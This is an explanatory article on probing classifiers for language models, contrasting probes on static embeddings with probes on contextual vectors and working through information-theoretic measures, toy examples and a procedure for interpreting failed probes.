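# Contextless and contextual probes: testing how a language model's modules process linguistic properties

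## Embeddings, modules and probes

A probe, also called a diagnostic classifier, is a small model that researchers train to predict a property of a text from the internal vectors of a larger neural network, usually a language model. A language model assigns probabilities to the words of a text. The property is usually one that linguists already have labels for, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb, whether it is singular or plural, or which other word in the sentence it depends on. Language models normally train on raw text, without these labels. If a probe can still predict part of speech from the model's vectors, the model has in some sense learned part of speech by itself. Researchers have disagreed about what that sense is for as long as they have used probes.

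A contextless probe receives only the model's stored vector for a word, which is the same in every sentence. A contextual probe receives vectors that the model computes while processing a particular sentence. Several learned modules lie between the stored vector and the model's prediction, and a probing result is hard to interpret without knowing each module's input.

### The model as a chain of modules

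A neural language model is a composition of functions. Each function, or module, has its own input and output and its own numerical parameters, and training adjusts all of these parameters together. Saphra and Lopez (2018), in *Understanding Learning Dynamics Of Language Models with SVCCA*, worked with a model short enough to write out in full. It is a two-layer LSTM (long short-term memory network), a recurrent design that goes through a text one word at a time and carries a memory forward. With $x_t$ for the word at position $t$, the model is:

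$$h^e_t = \text{embedding}(x_t)$$

$$h^1_t,\ c^1_t = \text{LSTM}_1(h^e_t,\ h^1_{t-1},\ c^1_{t-1})$$

$$h^2_t,\ c^2_t = \text{LSTM}_2(h^1_t,\ h^2_{t-1},\ c^2_{t-1})$$

$$\hat{x}_{t+1} \sim \text{softmax}(h^2_t)$$

The embedding module is a lookup table with one row of numbers for each of the roughly 20,000 words in the vocabulary. Training sets these numbers, and after that, looking up a word always returns the same row.

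The first recurrent layer takes as input the embedding of the current word, its own output from the previous step, and a cell state $c$, which is another memory vector that the layer passes to itself. Since each output depends on the previous one, the layer's output $h^1_t$ is a function of all the words $x_1 \dots x_t$, while the embedding $h^e_t$ is a function of $x_t$ alone. The second recurrent layer works the same way on the outputs of the first. The softmax layer then computes a score $s_k$ for every word $k$ in the vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities, $e^{s_k} / \sum_j e^{s_j}$, from which the model draws the next word.

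The transformer, the architecture behind current chatbots, has an equivalent for each of these parts. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe it as a running vector at each position, called the residual stream, to which the modules add their outputs. Leaving out normalisation steps, layer $l$ of a model with $L$ layers computes the vector for position $i$ as follows:

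$$x^0_i = \text{row of } W_E \text{ for token } t_i$$

$$x^{\text{mid},l}_i = x^{l-1}_i + \text{Attn}^l(x^{l-1}_1, \dots, x^{l-1}_i)$$

$$x^l_i = x^{\text{mid},l}_i + \text{FFN}^l(x^{\text{mid},l}_i)$$

$$P(t_{n+1} \mid t_1 \dots t_n) = \text{softmax}(x^L_n W_U)$$

A token is a word or a piece of a word, and $W_E$ is the embedding table. The attention block consists of several heads. At position $i$, a head compares the vector there with the vector at every position $j$ up to and including $i$, and turns the comparisons into weights $a_{ij}$ that sum to one. It then adds up the vectors in proportion to the weights:

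$$\text{head}(i) = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j W_V W_O, \qquad a_{ij} \propto \exp\!\left(\frac{(x_i W_Q)\cdot(x_j W_K)}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)$$

The matrices $W_Q, W_K, W_V$ and $W_O$ are the head's learned parameters, and $d_k$ is a fixed size that keeps the comparisons in a convenient range. The feedforward block computes $g(xW_{\text{in}})W_{\text{out}}$ at each position separately, where $g$ is a simple nonlinear function. Only attention moves information between words. The last matrix, $W_U$, serves the same function as the LSTM's softmax layer.

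An LSTM layer replaces the vector it receives, whereas a transformer layer adds to it, and this difference matters for probing. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of work on the internals of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) unroll the recursion and show that the vector at any layer equals the original embedding plus everything the attention and feedforward blocks have added since. The word's embedding is therefore still a term in the sum at the top layer.

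### Static and contextual vectors

The word "love" is a noun in "love is blind" and a verb in "they love music". The embedding table has one row for the word, its static embedding. That row may well reflect that the word is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, and perhaps even how often it is each. But the row is the same in both sentences, so no function of the row alone can distinguish the noun from the verb.

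The contextual vector is the one the model computes at the position of "love" during a particular run. In "they love music", this vector also depends on "they", and a pronoun just before "love" strongly suggests that "love" is a verb. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) uses a finer contrast, between "love is blind" and "greed can blind love". The word is a noun in both sentences, but it is the subject of the first and the direct object of the second, and again only the surrounding words show which role it has.

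The amount of context in a contextual vector depends on the model. The LSTM above reads from left to right, so in "love is blind" it computes $h^1_1$ from "love" alone. BERT, the transformer that Pimentel and colleagues probed, uses attention over words on both sides, so its vector for "love" can include information from the whole sentence. A vector may therefore be contextual, because the model computed it during the run, and still lack information about the words a probe would need.

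### Training and testing a probe

The simplest common probe is linear. It multiplies a vector $h$ by a matrix, adds a constant vector, and turns the resulting scores into probabilities over the labels:

$$q(y \mid h) = \text{softmax}(Wh + b)_y$$

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues fitted probes of this form to RoBERTa in *Conditional probing* (2021). RoBERTa is a relative of BERT whose vectors have 768 entries. For 17 part-of-speech tags, $W$ has 17 rows of 768 numbers and $b$ has 17 more, so the probe has 13,073 parameters, compared with more than a hundred million in the model.

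The procedure starts from a corpus in which every word has a label. The English one that Pimentel and colleagues used has 203,762 words for training and 24,958 for testing. The researcher runs the language model over each sentence and saves the vector at a chosen layer for each word, averaging the vectors where the model has split a word into pieces. From here on the language model's parameters stay fixed, which is why the literature speaks of frozen vectors. If they could change, the model would adapt to the tagging task and the result would describe a different network. The researcher then adjusts $W$ and $b$ by gradient descent to make the cross-entropy on the training words small:

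$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log_2 q(y_i \mid h_i)$$

The cross-entropy is the average surprise, in bits, at the correct label. It is zero if the probe always gives the correct label probability one, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. The last step is to apply the fitted probe to the test sentences, which were not used in the fitting, and report either the cross-entropy on them or the share of words the probe labels correctly.

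For a contextless probe, the researcher saves the static embedding instead and leaves the rest of the procedure unchanged. The probe now gets the same input every time "love" occurs, so it must give the same answer. If 60% of the occurrences are nouns, its best prediction is a probability of 0.6 for "noun". If it must choose a single label, it can be right at most 60% of the time on this word, whatever its architecture. This limit doesn't apply to words that always have the same part of speech, so the probe's overall accuracy can still be high. An accuracy figure is therefore hard to interpret on its own. As Belinkov points out in *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method, 87.8% may be a good or a poor result, depending on what simpler vectors or a simpler rule would have achieved.

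Probing began with static vectors, and Belinkov names two studies as perhaps the first. Köhn (2015), in *What's in an Embedding?*, used word embeddings in a variety of languages, partly because earlier evaluations had mostly covered only English and word similarity. Gupta, Boleda and colleagues (2015), in *Distributional vectors encode referential attributes*, fitted a standard regression model that recovered facts about the things words refer to, such as "Italy has 60 million inhabitants", with reasonable accuracy. Within a year or so, other researchers were fitting classifiers to the hidden states of recurrent translation systems, and the focus shifted from the quality of the word vectors themselves to how a network works.

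"Contextless" and "contextual" are descriptions of what a probe receives, and neither is the established name of a method. The literature more often speaks of non-contextual or type-level embeddings on one side and of contextual or token-level ones on the other. These labels all concern what went into the vector. Context can also come in at another point, through whatever else is available to the reader of the vector, where the reader may be a probe or the model's own next module. The two can vary independently:

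| | Reader receives this vector only | Reader also receives context |
|---|---|---|
| Static embedding | Contextless probe | First recurrent layer; attention in the first transformer layer |
| Contextual vector | Usual contextual probe; feedforward block | Second recurrent layer; attention in later layers |

A contextless probe and the first recurrent layer of the LSTM both take the vector $h^e_t$ as input. The probe gets only this vector, while the recurrent layer also gets $h^1_{t-1}$ and $c^1_{t-1}$, which summarise the sentence so far. Because of this difference, Saphra and Lopez object to drawing conclusions from embeddings alone.

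### Measuring information in bits

Accuracy says how often a probe is right. To say how much a vector reveals about a property, researchers turn to information theory, which starts from uncertainty. The entropy of a property $Y$ is

$$H(Y) = -\sum_y p(y) \log_2 p(y)$$

It is 1 bit for a fair coin and 4 bits for sixteen equally likely tags. For the sixteen tags in their English corpus, Pimentel and colleagues estimated 3.61 bits, less than 4 because some tags are much commoner than others. Conditional entropy, $H(Y \mid R)$, is the average uncertainty that remains once one knows the vector $R$. Mutual information is the difference:

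$$I(Y;R) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid R)$$

Calculating $H(Y \mid R)$ exactly requires the true probabilities, which are unknown, but a probe gives an upper bound. The probe's expected cross-entropy equals the true conditional entropy plus the probe's error, measured as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true distribution and the probe's. This error is never negative, so subtracting the cross-entropy from $H(Y)$ gives a lower bound on the mutual information. The best probe that Pimentel and colleagues found for BERT's English vectors left 0.23 bits of uncertainty about part of speech, which puts the mutual information at roughly 3.38 bits or more. A better probe tightens the bound, so they recommended using the strongest probe available, however complex.

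Mutual information takes no account of the computation needed to extract the information. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of an intercepted message in cipher, which has high mutual information with the enemy's plans because unlimited computation would decrypt it. By the data processing inequality, no computation on a piece of data can raise its mutual information with anything else. A language model computes its vectors from the sentence, so they cannot contain more information about the sentence's grammar than the sentence itself does. Pimentel and colleagues added that BERT almost certainly gives different vectors to different sentences. If so, one could in principle recover the sentence from its vectors, so they contain no less information either. On this measure, every contextual layer therefore scores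 the same as the plain text. Pimentel and colleagues took this as a reason to doubt that probing is well founded at all. Hewitt and colleagues concluded instead that mutual information is the wrong quantity to estimate. That seems the better conclusion, because a measure that cannot distinguish a sentence from its ciphertext is little help in judging what a particular module could do with either.

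Xu and colleagues' replacement is V-information. It depends on a predictive family $\mathcal{V}$, a set of functions that an observer may use to turn a vector into probabilities over labels; all linear probes of a given size form such a family. The remaining uncertainty is the smallest cross-entropy that any member can reach:

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid R) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 f[r](y)\right]$$

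$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y)$ is the same quantity when the functions get no vector and have to make one fixed guess. The V-information from $R$ to $Y$ is then

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(R \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid R)$$

The definition requires that the family $\mathcal{V}$ always allow the observer to ignore the vector, so V-information cannot fall below zero. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible function, V-information is ordinary mutual information.

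Suppose, for example, that "love" is a noun in half of its occurrences and a verb in the other half, so that its tag has an entropy of 1 bit. Its static embedding is the same in both uses, so the mutual information is 0 and no probe can bring the cross-entropy below 1 bit. Now suppose that some layer gives "love" a contextual vector of two numbers, $(a, b)$. In noun uses the vector is $(1, 1)$ or $(-1, -1)$, in verb uses it is $(1, -1)$ or $(-1, 1)$, and all four are equally common. The vector determines the tag completely, so the mutual information is 1 bit. But a linear probe weighs $a$ and $b$ separately, and each number alone is 1 as often for nouns as for verbs. The best linear probe therefore always gives each tag a probability of one half. Its cross-entropy is 1 bit, and the V-information for the linear family is 0. A probe with one hidden layer of two suitable units can compute $|a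 + b|$ and bring the cross-entropy arbitrarily close to zero, so the V-information for that larger family is 1 bit.

Suppose further that the next module in the network outputs the product $ab$, which is 1 for nouns and $-1$ for verbs. A linear probe on the product recovers the full bit. The module has added no mutual information, because its input already contained the full bit, but it has raised the linear V-information from 0 to 1 bit. Xu and colleagues describe this as computation creating usable information, which is a fair description of what a language model's layers do for one another. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes the same distinction for learned vectors in general, noting that a highly nonlinear encoding can carry much total information about a property but little that a given family of predictors can use.

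### Decodable, extractable, used

The claim that a model "encodes" part of speech can mean quite different things. Belinkov collected the terms that probing studies use for a good result, including quality, readability and extractability, and found that studies often use them without defining them precisely. Three claims are worth distinguishing.

A property is decodable from a vector by a given probe if that probe can predict the property from the vector. A successful probing experiment shows that the property is decodable by the probe used. In the example above, a probe with a hidden layer can decode the tag of "love" from $(a, b)$, but a linear probe cannot.

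A property is extractable by a module if a module with the same architecture could read the property from its input, whether or not the trained module does. In terms of V-information, $\mathcal{V}$ is the set of functions the module could compute under some setting of its parameters, and $R$ is everything the module receives. For example, a feedforward block could extract the tag from $(a, b)$, but the model's output layer, a linear map followed by a softmax, could not.

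A model uses a property if changing the property's encoding changes the model's later computation or output in the way expected for that property. Suppose a researcher altered the vector for "love" to indicate a verb instead of a noun. If the model used part of speech, its next-word predictions should shift towards words that follow verbs, such as "their" or "him". Testing this requires intervening in the running model, because a probe fitted to saved vectors doesn't affect the model's predictions.

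A model may not use all the information its modules could extract. *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2022) estimates that an English sentence carries 31.2 bits of information about its syntactic tree, the diagram of which word depends on which. A probe with exactly the form of an attention head could extract up to 28.0 of those bits from BERT's vectors, but none of the learned heads examined in BERT computed attention weights that closely resembled a syntactic tree. The study left open whether BERT uses this information, since several heads might each rely on part of the tree. Saphra and Lopez mention a clearer case from machine translation, in which a classifier could often predict the correct tense from a system's vectors even though the system produced the wrong one.

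Barez and colleagues consider it an inappropriate use of probing to conclude from low accuracy that a property is not encoded. The vector may encode the property in a form that the probe cannot decode, as with $(a, b)$ and the linear probe. Or the vector may hold only part of the information needed, and the module that receives it may get the rest from elsewhere. The first recurrent layer does this each time it combines the embedding of "love" with its memory of the preceding words.

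## Deciding what a failed probe on a static embedding shows

Early probing studies tended to treat a low score as a sign that the information was missing. Belinkov quotes two of them. One, on recurrent networks, took low accuracy to suggest that the information "is not represented in the hidden state". The other, on sentence vectors, concluded that a property no classifier could predict was not encoded, then softened this to "not encoded in a useful way", given how the vector was likely to be used. The softer version is a significant concession, because the module that uses a vector is rarely built like the probe. The mismatch is especially large for a static embedding, which the model soon combines with information from the neighbouring words.

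### Saphra and Lopez's argument

The feedforward probe in Saphra and Lopez's comparisons has a hidden layer of rectified linear units (ReLUs), each of which outputs $\max(0, z)$ for its input $z$, followed by a softmax. They imagine a researcher who fits the same feedforward probe to each layer of a language model and finds that it can predict a word's tag from a recurrent layer but not from the embedding layer. The researcher might be tempted to conclude that "tag information relies heavily on context".

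They offer two other explanations. The embedding may encode the tag in a form meant for a recurrent layer, which, unlike the probe, has a context vector to help interpret it. Or the probe's activation functions may have a different output range from those of the module that normally takes the embedding as input. They use this thought experiment, which is not a reported result, to argue for comparing each module with the same kind of module in a tagging model.

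Saphra's doctoral thesis, *Training Dynamics of Neural Language Models* (2021), states the complaint more broadly, saying that diagnostic classifiers do not reflect "how each layer expects to interact with the model as a whole". The sentence comes from a February 2019 draft of the paper, which the thesis reprints. The later text of the paper drops it and keeps the two explanations. A chapter written for the thesis similarly observes that not all representations are "expecting" a linear classifier. The point is that the embedding table trains alongside the recurrent layer, so its values only have to be convenient for that layer, and nothing in training makes them convenient for a probe added later.

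The equations Saphra gives for the LSTM show how different the two readers are. Part of what the layer writes into its memory at each step is a product:

$$\sigma(W_i x_t + V_i h_{t-1} + b_i) \cdot (W_g x_t + V_g h_{t-1} + b_g)$$

Here $x_t$ is the embedding, $h_{t-1}$ is the layer's previous output, and $\sigma$ is a function that rises from 0 to 1. The first factor is a gate that controls how much of the second factor gets through. The gate can depend on the context and the second factor depends on the word, so the layer can multiply a function of the context by a function of the word. A probe on the embedding can't do this because it doesn't receive $h_{t-1}$.

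The explanation from activation ranges is weaker in principle. A feedforward probe starts by multiplying its input by a matrix and adding a constant, so it can rescale and shift the input, and with enough ReLUs it can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region. A difference in range therefore cannot hide a property from every feedforward probe, though it can hide one from the probes researchers fit, which have a few hundred units and a limited training set. The worry that a property may be present in a form the probe handles badly is still sound, but it doesn't depend on ranges.

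The two explanations describe different situations, and an invented example of each shows how far apart they are.

### Case A: the context is missing

Imagine a language with two kinds of word. Plain words are nouns after an article and verbs everywhere else. Reversed words are verbs after an article and nouns everywhere else. The static embedding holds one bit, $e$, which is $+1$ for a plain word and $-1$ for a reversed one. The context supplies another bit, $c$, which is $+1$ after an article and $-1$ elsewhere. The two bits are independent and each value is equally common. With $+1$ for a noun and $-1$ for a verb, the tag is their product:

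| Word bit $e$ | Context bit $c$ | Tag $t = ec$ |
|---|---|---|
| $+1$ (plain) | $+1$ (after an article) | $+1$ (noun) |
| $+1$ (plain) | $-1$ (elsewhere) | $-1$ (verb) |
| $-1$ (reversed) | $+1$ (after an article) | $-1$ (verb) |
| $-1$ (reversed) | $-1$ (elsewhere) | $+1$ (noun) |

A probe on $e$ scores 50%. A plain word is a noun half the time, and so is a reversed word, so knowing $e$ leaves the full bit of uncertainty about the tag:

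$$I(E;T) = H(T) - H(T \mid E) = 1 - 1 = 0$$

Xu and colleagues prove that when a vector and a property are independent, the V-information is zero for every predictive family, however large. If a probe fails for this reason, no other probe can do better.

The picture changes once the context is known. Conditional mutual information measures how much $E$ reveals about $T$ to a reader that already has $C$:

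$$I(E;T \mid C) = H(T \mid C) - H(T \mid E, C) = 1 - 0 = 1 \text{ bit}$$

A module that multiplies $e$ by $c$ gets every tag right, and an LSTM can do this with two memory units. The first unit's gate lets $e$ through when $c = +1$, and the second unit's gate lets $-e$ through when $c = -1$. One unit always holds the correct tag and the other is close to zero, so their sum has the sign of the tag, and a linear probe on the layer's output can read it. This produces the pattern that Saphra and Lopez describe, in which a probe fails on the embedding but succeeds one layer up.

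Natural languages are less extreme than this example, since most English words tend to be used as one part of speech. The example isolates the information that a contextless probe is bound to miss.

### Case B: the form is wrong

Some properties, such as the grammatical gender of a noun, never vary with the sentence. Suppose each noun's embedding contains two numbers, $a$ and $b$, each $+1$ or $-1$, with all four combinations equally common. Let the gender be $y = ab$, where $+1$ is masculine and $-1$ is feminine. The earlier example of "love" used the same arithmetic, but here both numbers are in the static embedding, so it completely determines the gender.

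A linear probe computes a score $s = w_1 a + w_2 b + k$ and predicts masculine when it is positive. To get all four combinations right, it would need

$$w_1 + w_2 + k > 0 \quad \text{and} \quad -w_1 - w_2 + k > 0$$

for the two masculine ones. Adding these gives $k > 0$. The two feminine combinations require $w_1 - w_2 + k < 0$ and $-w_1 + w_2 + k < 0$, which add up to $k < 0$. Both cannot hold, so no linear threshold gets more than three of the four cases right. The rule $a + b - 1 > 0$ does get three.

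The linear V-information is nevertheless zero, as it was for "love". The probe's loss on one noun is $\log_2(1 + e^{-ys})$, where $e$ is the base of natural logarithms. This function is convex, so its average is at least its value at the average of $ys$. That average is

$$\mathbb{E}[ab(w_1 a + w_2 b + k)] = w_1\mathbb{E}[b] + w_2\mathbb{E}[a] + k\,\mathbb{E}[ab] = 0$$

The loss therefore cannot fall below $\log_2 2 = 1$ bit, which the probe already reaches by ignoring the embedding. With $s = a + b - 1$, the rule that scores 75% has a higher cross-entropy, about 1.44 bits, because it assigns high probability to the wrong label in the one case it misclassifies. Researchers who report accuracy could therefore claim partial success on the same embeddings for which researchers who report bits find nothing.

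Two ReLUs, $\max(0, a+b)$ and $\max(0, -a-b)$, are enough to compute $ab$ without any context. They add up to the $|a+b|$ of the earlier example, and subtracting 1 gives $ab$. An LSTM layer could do the same by using $a$ to control the gates and passing $b$ through them, and a linear probe on its output would again succeed where a linear probe on the embedding had failed.

The best possible accuracies in the two cases are:

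| Reader | Case A, embedding alone | Case A, embedding and context | Case B, embedding alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear threshold | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| Two ReLUs | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Any function | 50% | 100% | 100% |

Case A requires adding the context, because no better probe can make up for its absence, whereas case B requires only a different probe. A researcher who suspects missing context might append $c$ to the embedding and fit another linear probe, but that probe would again find zero bits (middle column), because adding the context turns case A into case B. The probe must also be able to combine the embedding with the context.

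### Telling the cases apart

For static embeddings there is a simple way to distinguish the cases before fitting any probe. The limit on a contextless probe's accuracy for a single word, averaged over all the words in a corpus, gives a ceiling on its overall accuracy:

$$\sum_w p(w)\, \max_t\, p(t \mid w)$$

The ceiling is the score for always guessing each word's most frequent label. A labelled corpus is enough to estimate it, but rare words need care because a word that occurs only once looks unambiguous. The ceiling is 50% in case A and 100% in case B. A probe at the ceiling needs context to score higher, while one well below it is failing to use what the word's identity already determines.

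A probe on static embeddings can score below the ceiling even if training has removed no information from them. Saphra and Lopez note that, given enough labelled examples, probes often do better on random vectors than on learned ones. Saphra explains why this can happen with unambiguous words. A learned table places "philosophy" near "philosophical", which makes it harder for a simple probe to memorise a separate label for each. Both tables identify the word, but random vectors are far apart, so the probe can distinguish them more easily.

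Numbers provide a real counterpart of case B. The value of 42 is the same in every sentence, so missing context cannot explain a probe's failure to read it from the static embedding. In *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025) studied open models from the Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 series, all of which have a separate token for each integer from 0 to 999. Earlier probes had recovered numbers from language models only roughly, which suggested that the models represented them imprecisely. But plots of the embeddings showed wave-like patterns, so Kadlčík and colleagues built a probe that compares a projection of the embedding with a fixed set of sines and cosines for each candidate number. They tested it on numbers absent from its training data, so it could not rely on memorisation. It recovered the exact integer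 with near-perfect accuracy in almost every model and consistently beat a linear regression, a logarithmic one and a probe based on binary digits. Its accuracy was zero on random vectors and on the real embeddings in shuffled order.

The form of the probe mattered more here than its size. *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* (2024) compared linear probes with networks that had a hidden layer of 256 units, found no clear advantage for the larger ones, and concluded that models encode number values linearly or nearly so. That study probed hidden states rather than static embeddings, so the two results don't directly contradict each other. But it shows that a general-purpose nonlinear probe can miss a gain that a probe with the right structure might find.

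Even the sinusoidal probe did poorly on one model, OLMo 2 32B, whose embeddings barely show the wave pattern. Yet this model made errors on only 0.05% of additions and 0.37% of subtractions, so the probe's failure is not evidence that the model doesn't encode the numbers' values.

Sometimes a linear probe fails because of how the labels are defined. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) describes a model trained on moves from the board game Othello. Probes were trained to predict from the model's internal vectors whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes did this poorly, and nonlinear ones did it well. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that linear accuracy with these labels stayed between 74.9% and 75.8% at every layer. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) relabelled the discs as belonging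 to the player about to move or to the opponent, and linear probes could then read the board. The arithmetic is the same as in case B. If $m$ is $+1$ for a disc of the player to move, and $p$ is $+1$ when that player is black, then a disc is black when $mp = +1$. The Othello vectors are contextual, but the same problem can arise with linguistic labels, which linguists chose for their own purposes.

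### The objection that the probe is right

Someone might object that the probe's result in case A is correct, because the embedding alone carries no information about the tag. On this view, Saphra and Lopez expect the probe to detect information that isn't there.

Even if the objection is right, nothing that reads only the static embedding can predict the tag better than chance. Saphra and Lopez would agree, since they say that the embedding layer cannot learn the nuances that decide how a word is tagged in context. The objection is also compatible with the conclusion that the tag relies on context, because in case A it does. Saphra and Lopez's explanation from the missing context vector is therefore not an alternative to that conclusion. The conclusion would be false only in case B, where the embedding determines the property and the next layer merely rearranges it.

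The objection does not justify the further conclusion that the embedding contributes nothing and the model gets the tag from the context. By that reasoning, a probe on $c$ alone, which also scores 50%, would show that the context contributes nothing and the model gets the tag from the word. Both inputs are needed to determine the tag, and replacing a plain word with a reversed one in the same position flips it. In the terms used earlier, the tag is not decodable from the embedding by any probe, but it is extractable by the first recurrent layer, which receives both bits. Neither result shows whether a trained layer uses them.

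Researchers also disagree about how much repeated failure proves. *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that if all attempted probes fail, this is strong but defeasible evidence that the information is absent, and that the network is probably using something like a look-up table instead. *Excess Separability* (2026), a study of how to detect benchmark questions in a model's training data, calls a negative result weak evidence of absence. It argues that a failed linear probe shows only that the property is not linearly decodable at the chosen point.

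The weaker reading is safer for a single probe, but the stronger one can be right when several probes differ enough. Ten linear probes with different training settings would all fail in case B for the same reason, so they should count as one. Failures from a linear probe, a wide nonlinear one and a periodic one would be stronger evidence. Even then, the inference to a look-up table can be wrong, as in case A, where every probe on the embedding fails because the tag isn't there, and the model computes it by combining the word with its context.

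### When the static vector is the right thing to test

A contextless test is the right design for questions about the embedding itself. Grindrod and Grindrod, for example, ask whether RoBERTa's static embeddings hold anything like the meanings of words or are placeholders to which the attention layers add meaning later. They call the second view "meaning eliminativism", after a position in the philosophy of language on which speakers need no fixed store of word meanings. Giving the test access to context would spoil it, because any meaning it found might have come from the other words.

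In *Word Meanings in Transformer Language Models*, Grindrod and Grindrod (2025) used k-means, which groups nearby vectors without labels, instead of fitting a classifier. They sorted the embeddings of all 50,265 tokens into 200 clusters, then set aside 74 clusters of symbols, word fragments or a few variants of one word. Of the other 126, they listed 67 as clear examples of grouping by meaning, including clusters for family relations, smells, body parts and clothing.

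Since a reader can find themes in almost any list of words, they added a statistical test. They used published ratings of English words for five attributes: pleasantness (valence), concreteness, iconicity (resemblance between a word's form and its meaning), tabooness, and the age at which people learn the word. For each cluster, they calculated how probable its distribution of ratings would be if its words were drawn at random from all the rated words, and compared that probability with those of 100,000 random sets of the same size. In one cluster, with words such as "horrible" and "ridiculous", 270 of 340 rated words (about 79%) fell into the three least pleasant of eight bins, compared with 18% of all rated words.

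| Attribute | Clusters with an improbable distribution, out of 200 |
|---|---|
| Concreteness | 60 |
| Age of acquisition | 36 |
| Valence | 27 |
| Iconicity | 9 |
| Tabooness | 6 |

The threshold was 5 in 100,000, so chance alone would produce an average of 0.01 clusters per attribute. Seventy-three clusters passed for at least one attribute. Grindrod and Grindrod discount a few that contained too few rated words. They also warn that a cluster may follow a correlated property instead of the attribute itself. For example, the iconicity result might reflect the number of syllables.

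This is good evidence against the placeholder view, but it is less informative about how much meaning the embeddings hold. The normalised mutual information between cluster and valence was low because most clusters had an ordinary spread of ratings, but a cluster number is a very coarse summary of an embedding's 768 numbers. So the 127 clusters that passed for no attribute don't show that their words' embeddings lack this information. Grindrod and Grindrod also conclude that language models still require a lexical store to understand text, which clustering can't establish. The information is in the table, but the study did not test whether RoBERTa's attention layers use it.

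### Checking the instrument

A null result can also come from a probe that would have found nothing even if the property were present. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), which tests whether language models can report changes made to their own activations, guards against this by running the full procedure on a model trained to make such reports, to confirm that the procedure can detect them. It also drops from its main analysis any site where a linear probe finds almost no trace of the change, since a model's failure to report the change there would be uninformative.

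*Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026), a study of a different question, shows what happens without such a check. It tested whether Gemma-4-31B-it, an open model from Google, represents the option it rejects. Each prompt described a small branching map whose locations had arbitrary names, and the model chose between two branches. A probe read the model's internal vector just before the answer and had to pick out a location on the rejected branch from six names. The vector was contextual, but the probe represented the names by their static embeddings. The probe was right on both maps in 2.0% of 293 pairs. Random guessing would give 2.8%, and a baseline that used simple features of the text and the model's choice reached 19.5%.

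Sion then tried the same kind of probe on an easier target, the first location on the branch the model had chosen, which the prompt states outright. Accuracy was near chance there too. It rose to about 96% when the probe used contextual vectors for the names, taken from the points where the model reads them. The original failure was therefore weak evidence about rejected options. But a control that received only the chosen letter and the contextual vectors of the names identified the easier target perfectly in some settings, so the added context could itself give away the answer.

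A redesigned experiment required the probe to reach 80% accuracy on the easy target. At first it reached 39.9%, so Sion classed the null result on the rejected branch as inconclusive. With more data and a different layer, accuracy on the easy target rose to 88.6%. Accuracy on the rejected branch was still only 52.1%, against 50% for guessing, in the condition that kept the names' vectors identical across paired maps. This second null result deserves more weight, although it covers only one probe at one layer.

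A contextless probe's failure is also informative when the same probe succeeds on another model's embeddings. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) used a probe that places number embeddings on a circle and reads off the last digit. The probe was right 84% of the time on embeddings from a model trained to add nine-digit numbers, and 11% of the time, near chance, on embeddings from a model trained on three-digit addition. Since the probe works on the first model's embeddings, its failure on the second model's is good evidence that they lack this circular arrangement, though the last digit could still be encoded in another way.

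Sample size matters too. Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, work out when a linear probe for social bias has enough data to find anything. Let $\alpha$ be the share of inputs that carry evidence of the property, $n$ the number of inputs, and $s$ the distance between the two classes relative to the spread within them. A test with false-positive rate $\delta$ and a probability $1 - \gamma$ of detecting a real effect needs $\alpha$ to exceed roughly

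$$\alpha^*(n) \approx \frac{2.05\,(z_{1-\delta} + z_{1-\gamma})}{s\sqrt{n}}$$

where $z_q$ is the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability $q$. For the common choice of a 5% false-positive rate and an 80% chance of detection, with $s = 1$ and 400 inputs, about 26% of the inputs must carry evidence. With 1,600 inputs the figure halves. Below the threshold, Hai and Li argue, an auditor should report that the test was underpowered, and should not call the model unbiased.

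The formula assumes bell-shaped clusters and doesn't transfer directly to part of speech, but static embeddings make the underlying problem worse because each word has only one vector. Saphra and Lopez's Wikipedia training set for tagging has about 665,000 words of running text, but a contextless probe would have at most one vector to learn from for each of the roughly 20,000 words in their vocabulary. For the integers from 0 to 999, it would have at most 1,000 vectors. Repeated occurrences of a word give more information about how often it takes each label, but none about how embeddings vary with the property.

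### A procedure for a null result

1. **Work out the ceiling.** Calculate the score for guessing each word's most frequent label. If the probe has reached it, a better reader of the same embedding won't help, and the next thing to try is context (step 4).
2. **Check that the probe could have succeeded.** Run it on a property known to be present in the same vectors, with a similar number of distinct words, and refit it on shuffled labels to see what chance looks like. If it fails on the known property, the result is inconclusive.
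3. **Change the reader and keep the vector.** Try a nonlinear probe, then one whose form suits any pattern visible in the embeddings, and consider whether the labels could be redefined. Success at this step means that the property was in the embedding all along, as in case B.
4. **Add the context, with a reader that can combine it with the word.** Compare the result with a probe that receives the context alone. If the word and context together do better, the embedding contributes something that a contextless probe could not show, as in case A.
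5. **Limit the conclusion to what failed.** "A linear probe trained on 5,000 nouns could not predict gender from the static embeddings" is a finding. "The model does not represent gender" would need evidence about the modules that read those embeddings.

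## Measuring what context adds to the word itself

A probe on a contextual vector can mislead in the opposite direction, by succeeding too easily. The vector may still identify the word, which may be almost enough to determine the answer. It may also identify the neighbouring words, and the probe may work out the answer from those. In both cases, a high score suggests that the model has analysed the sentence, when the score may come largely from the word's identity or the probe's own computation.

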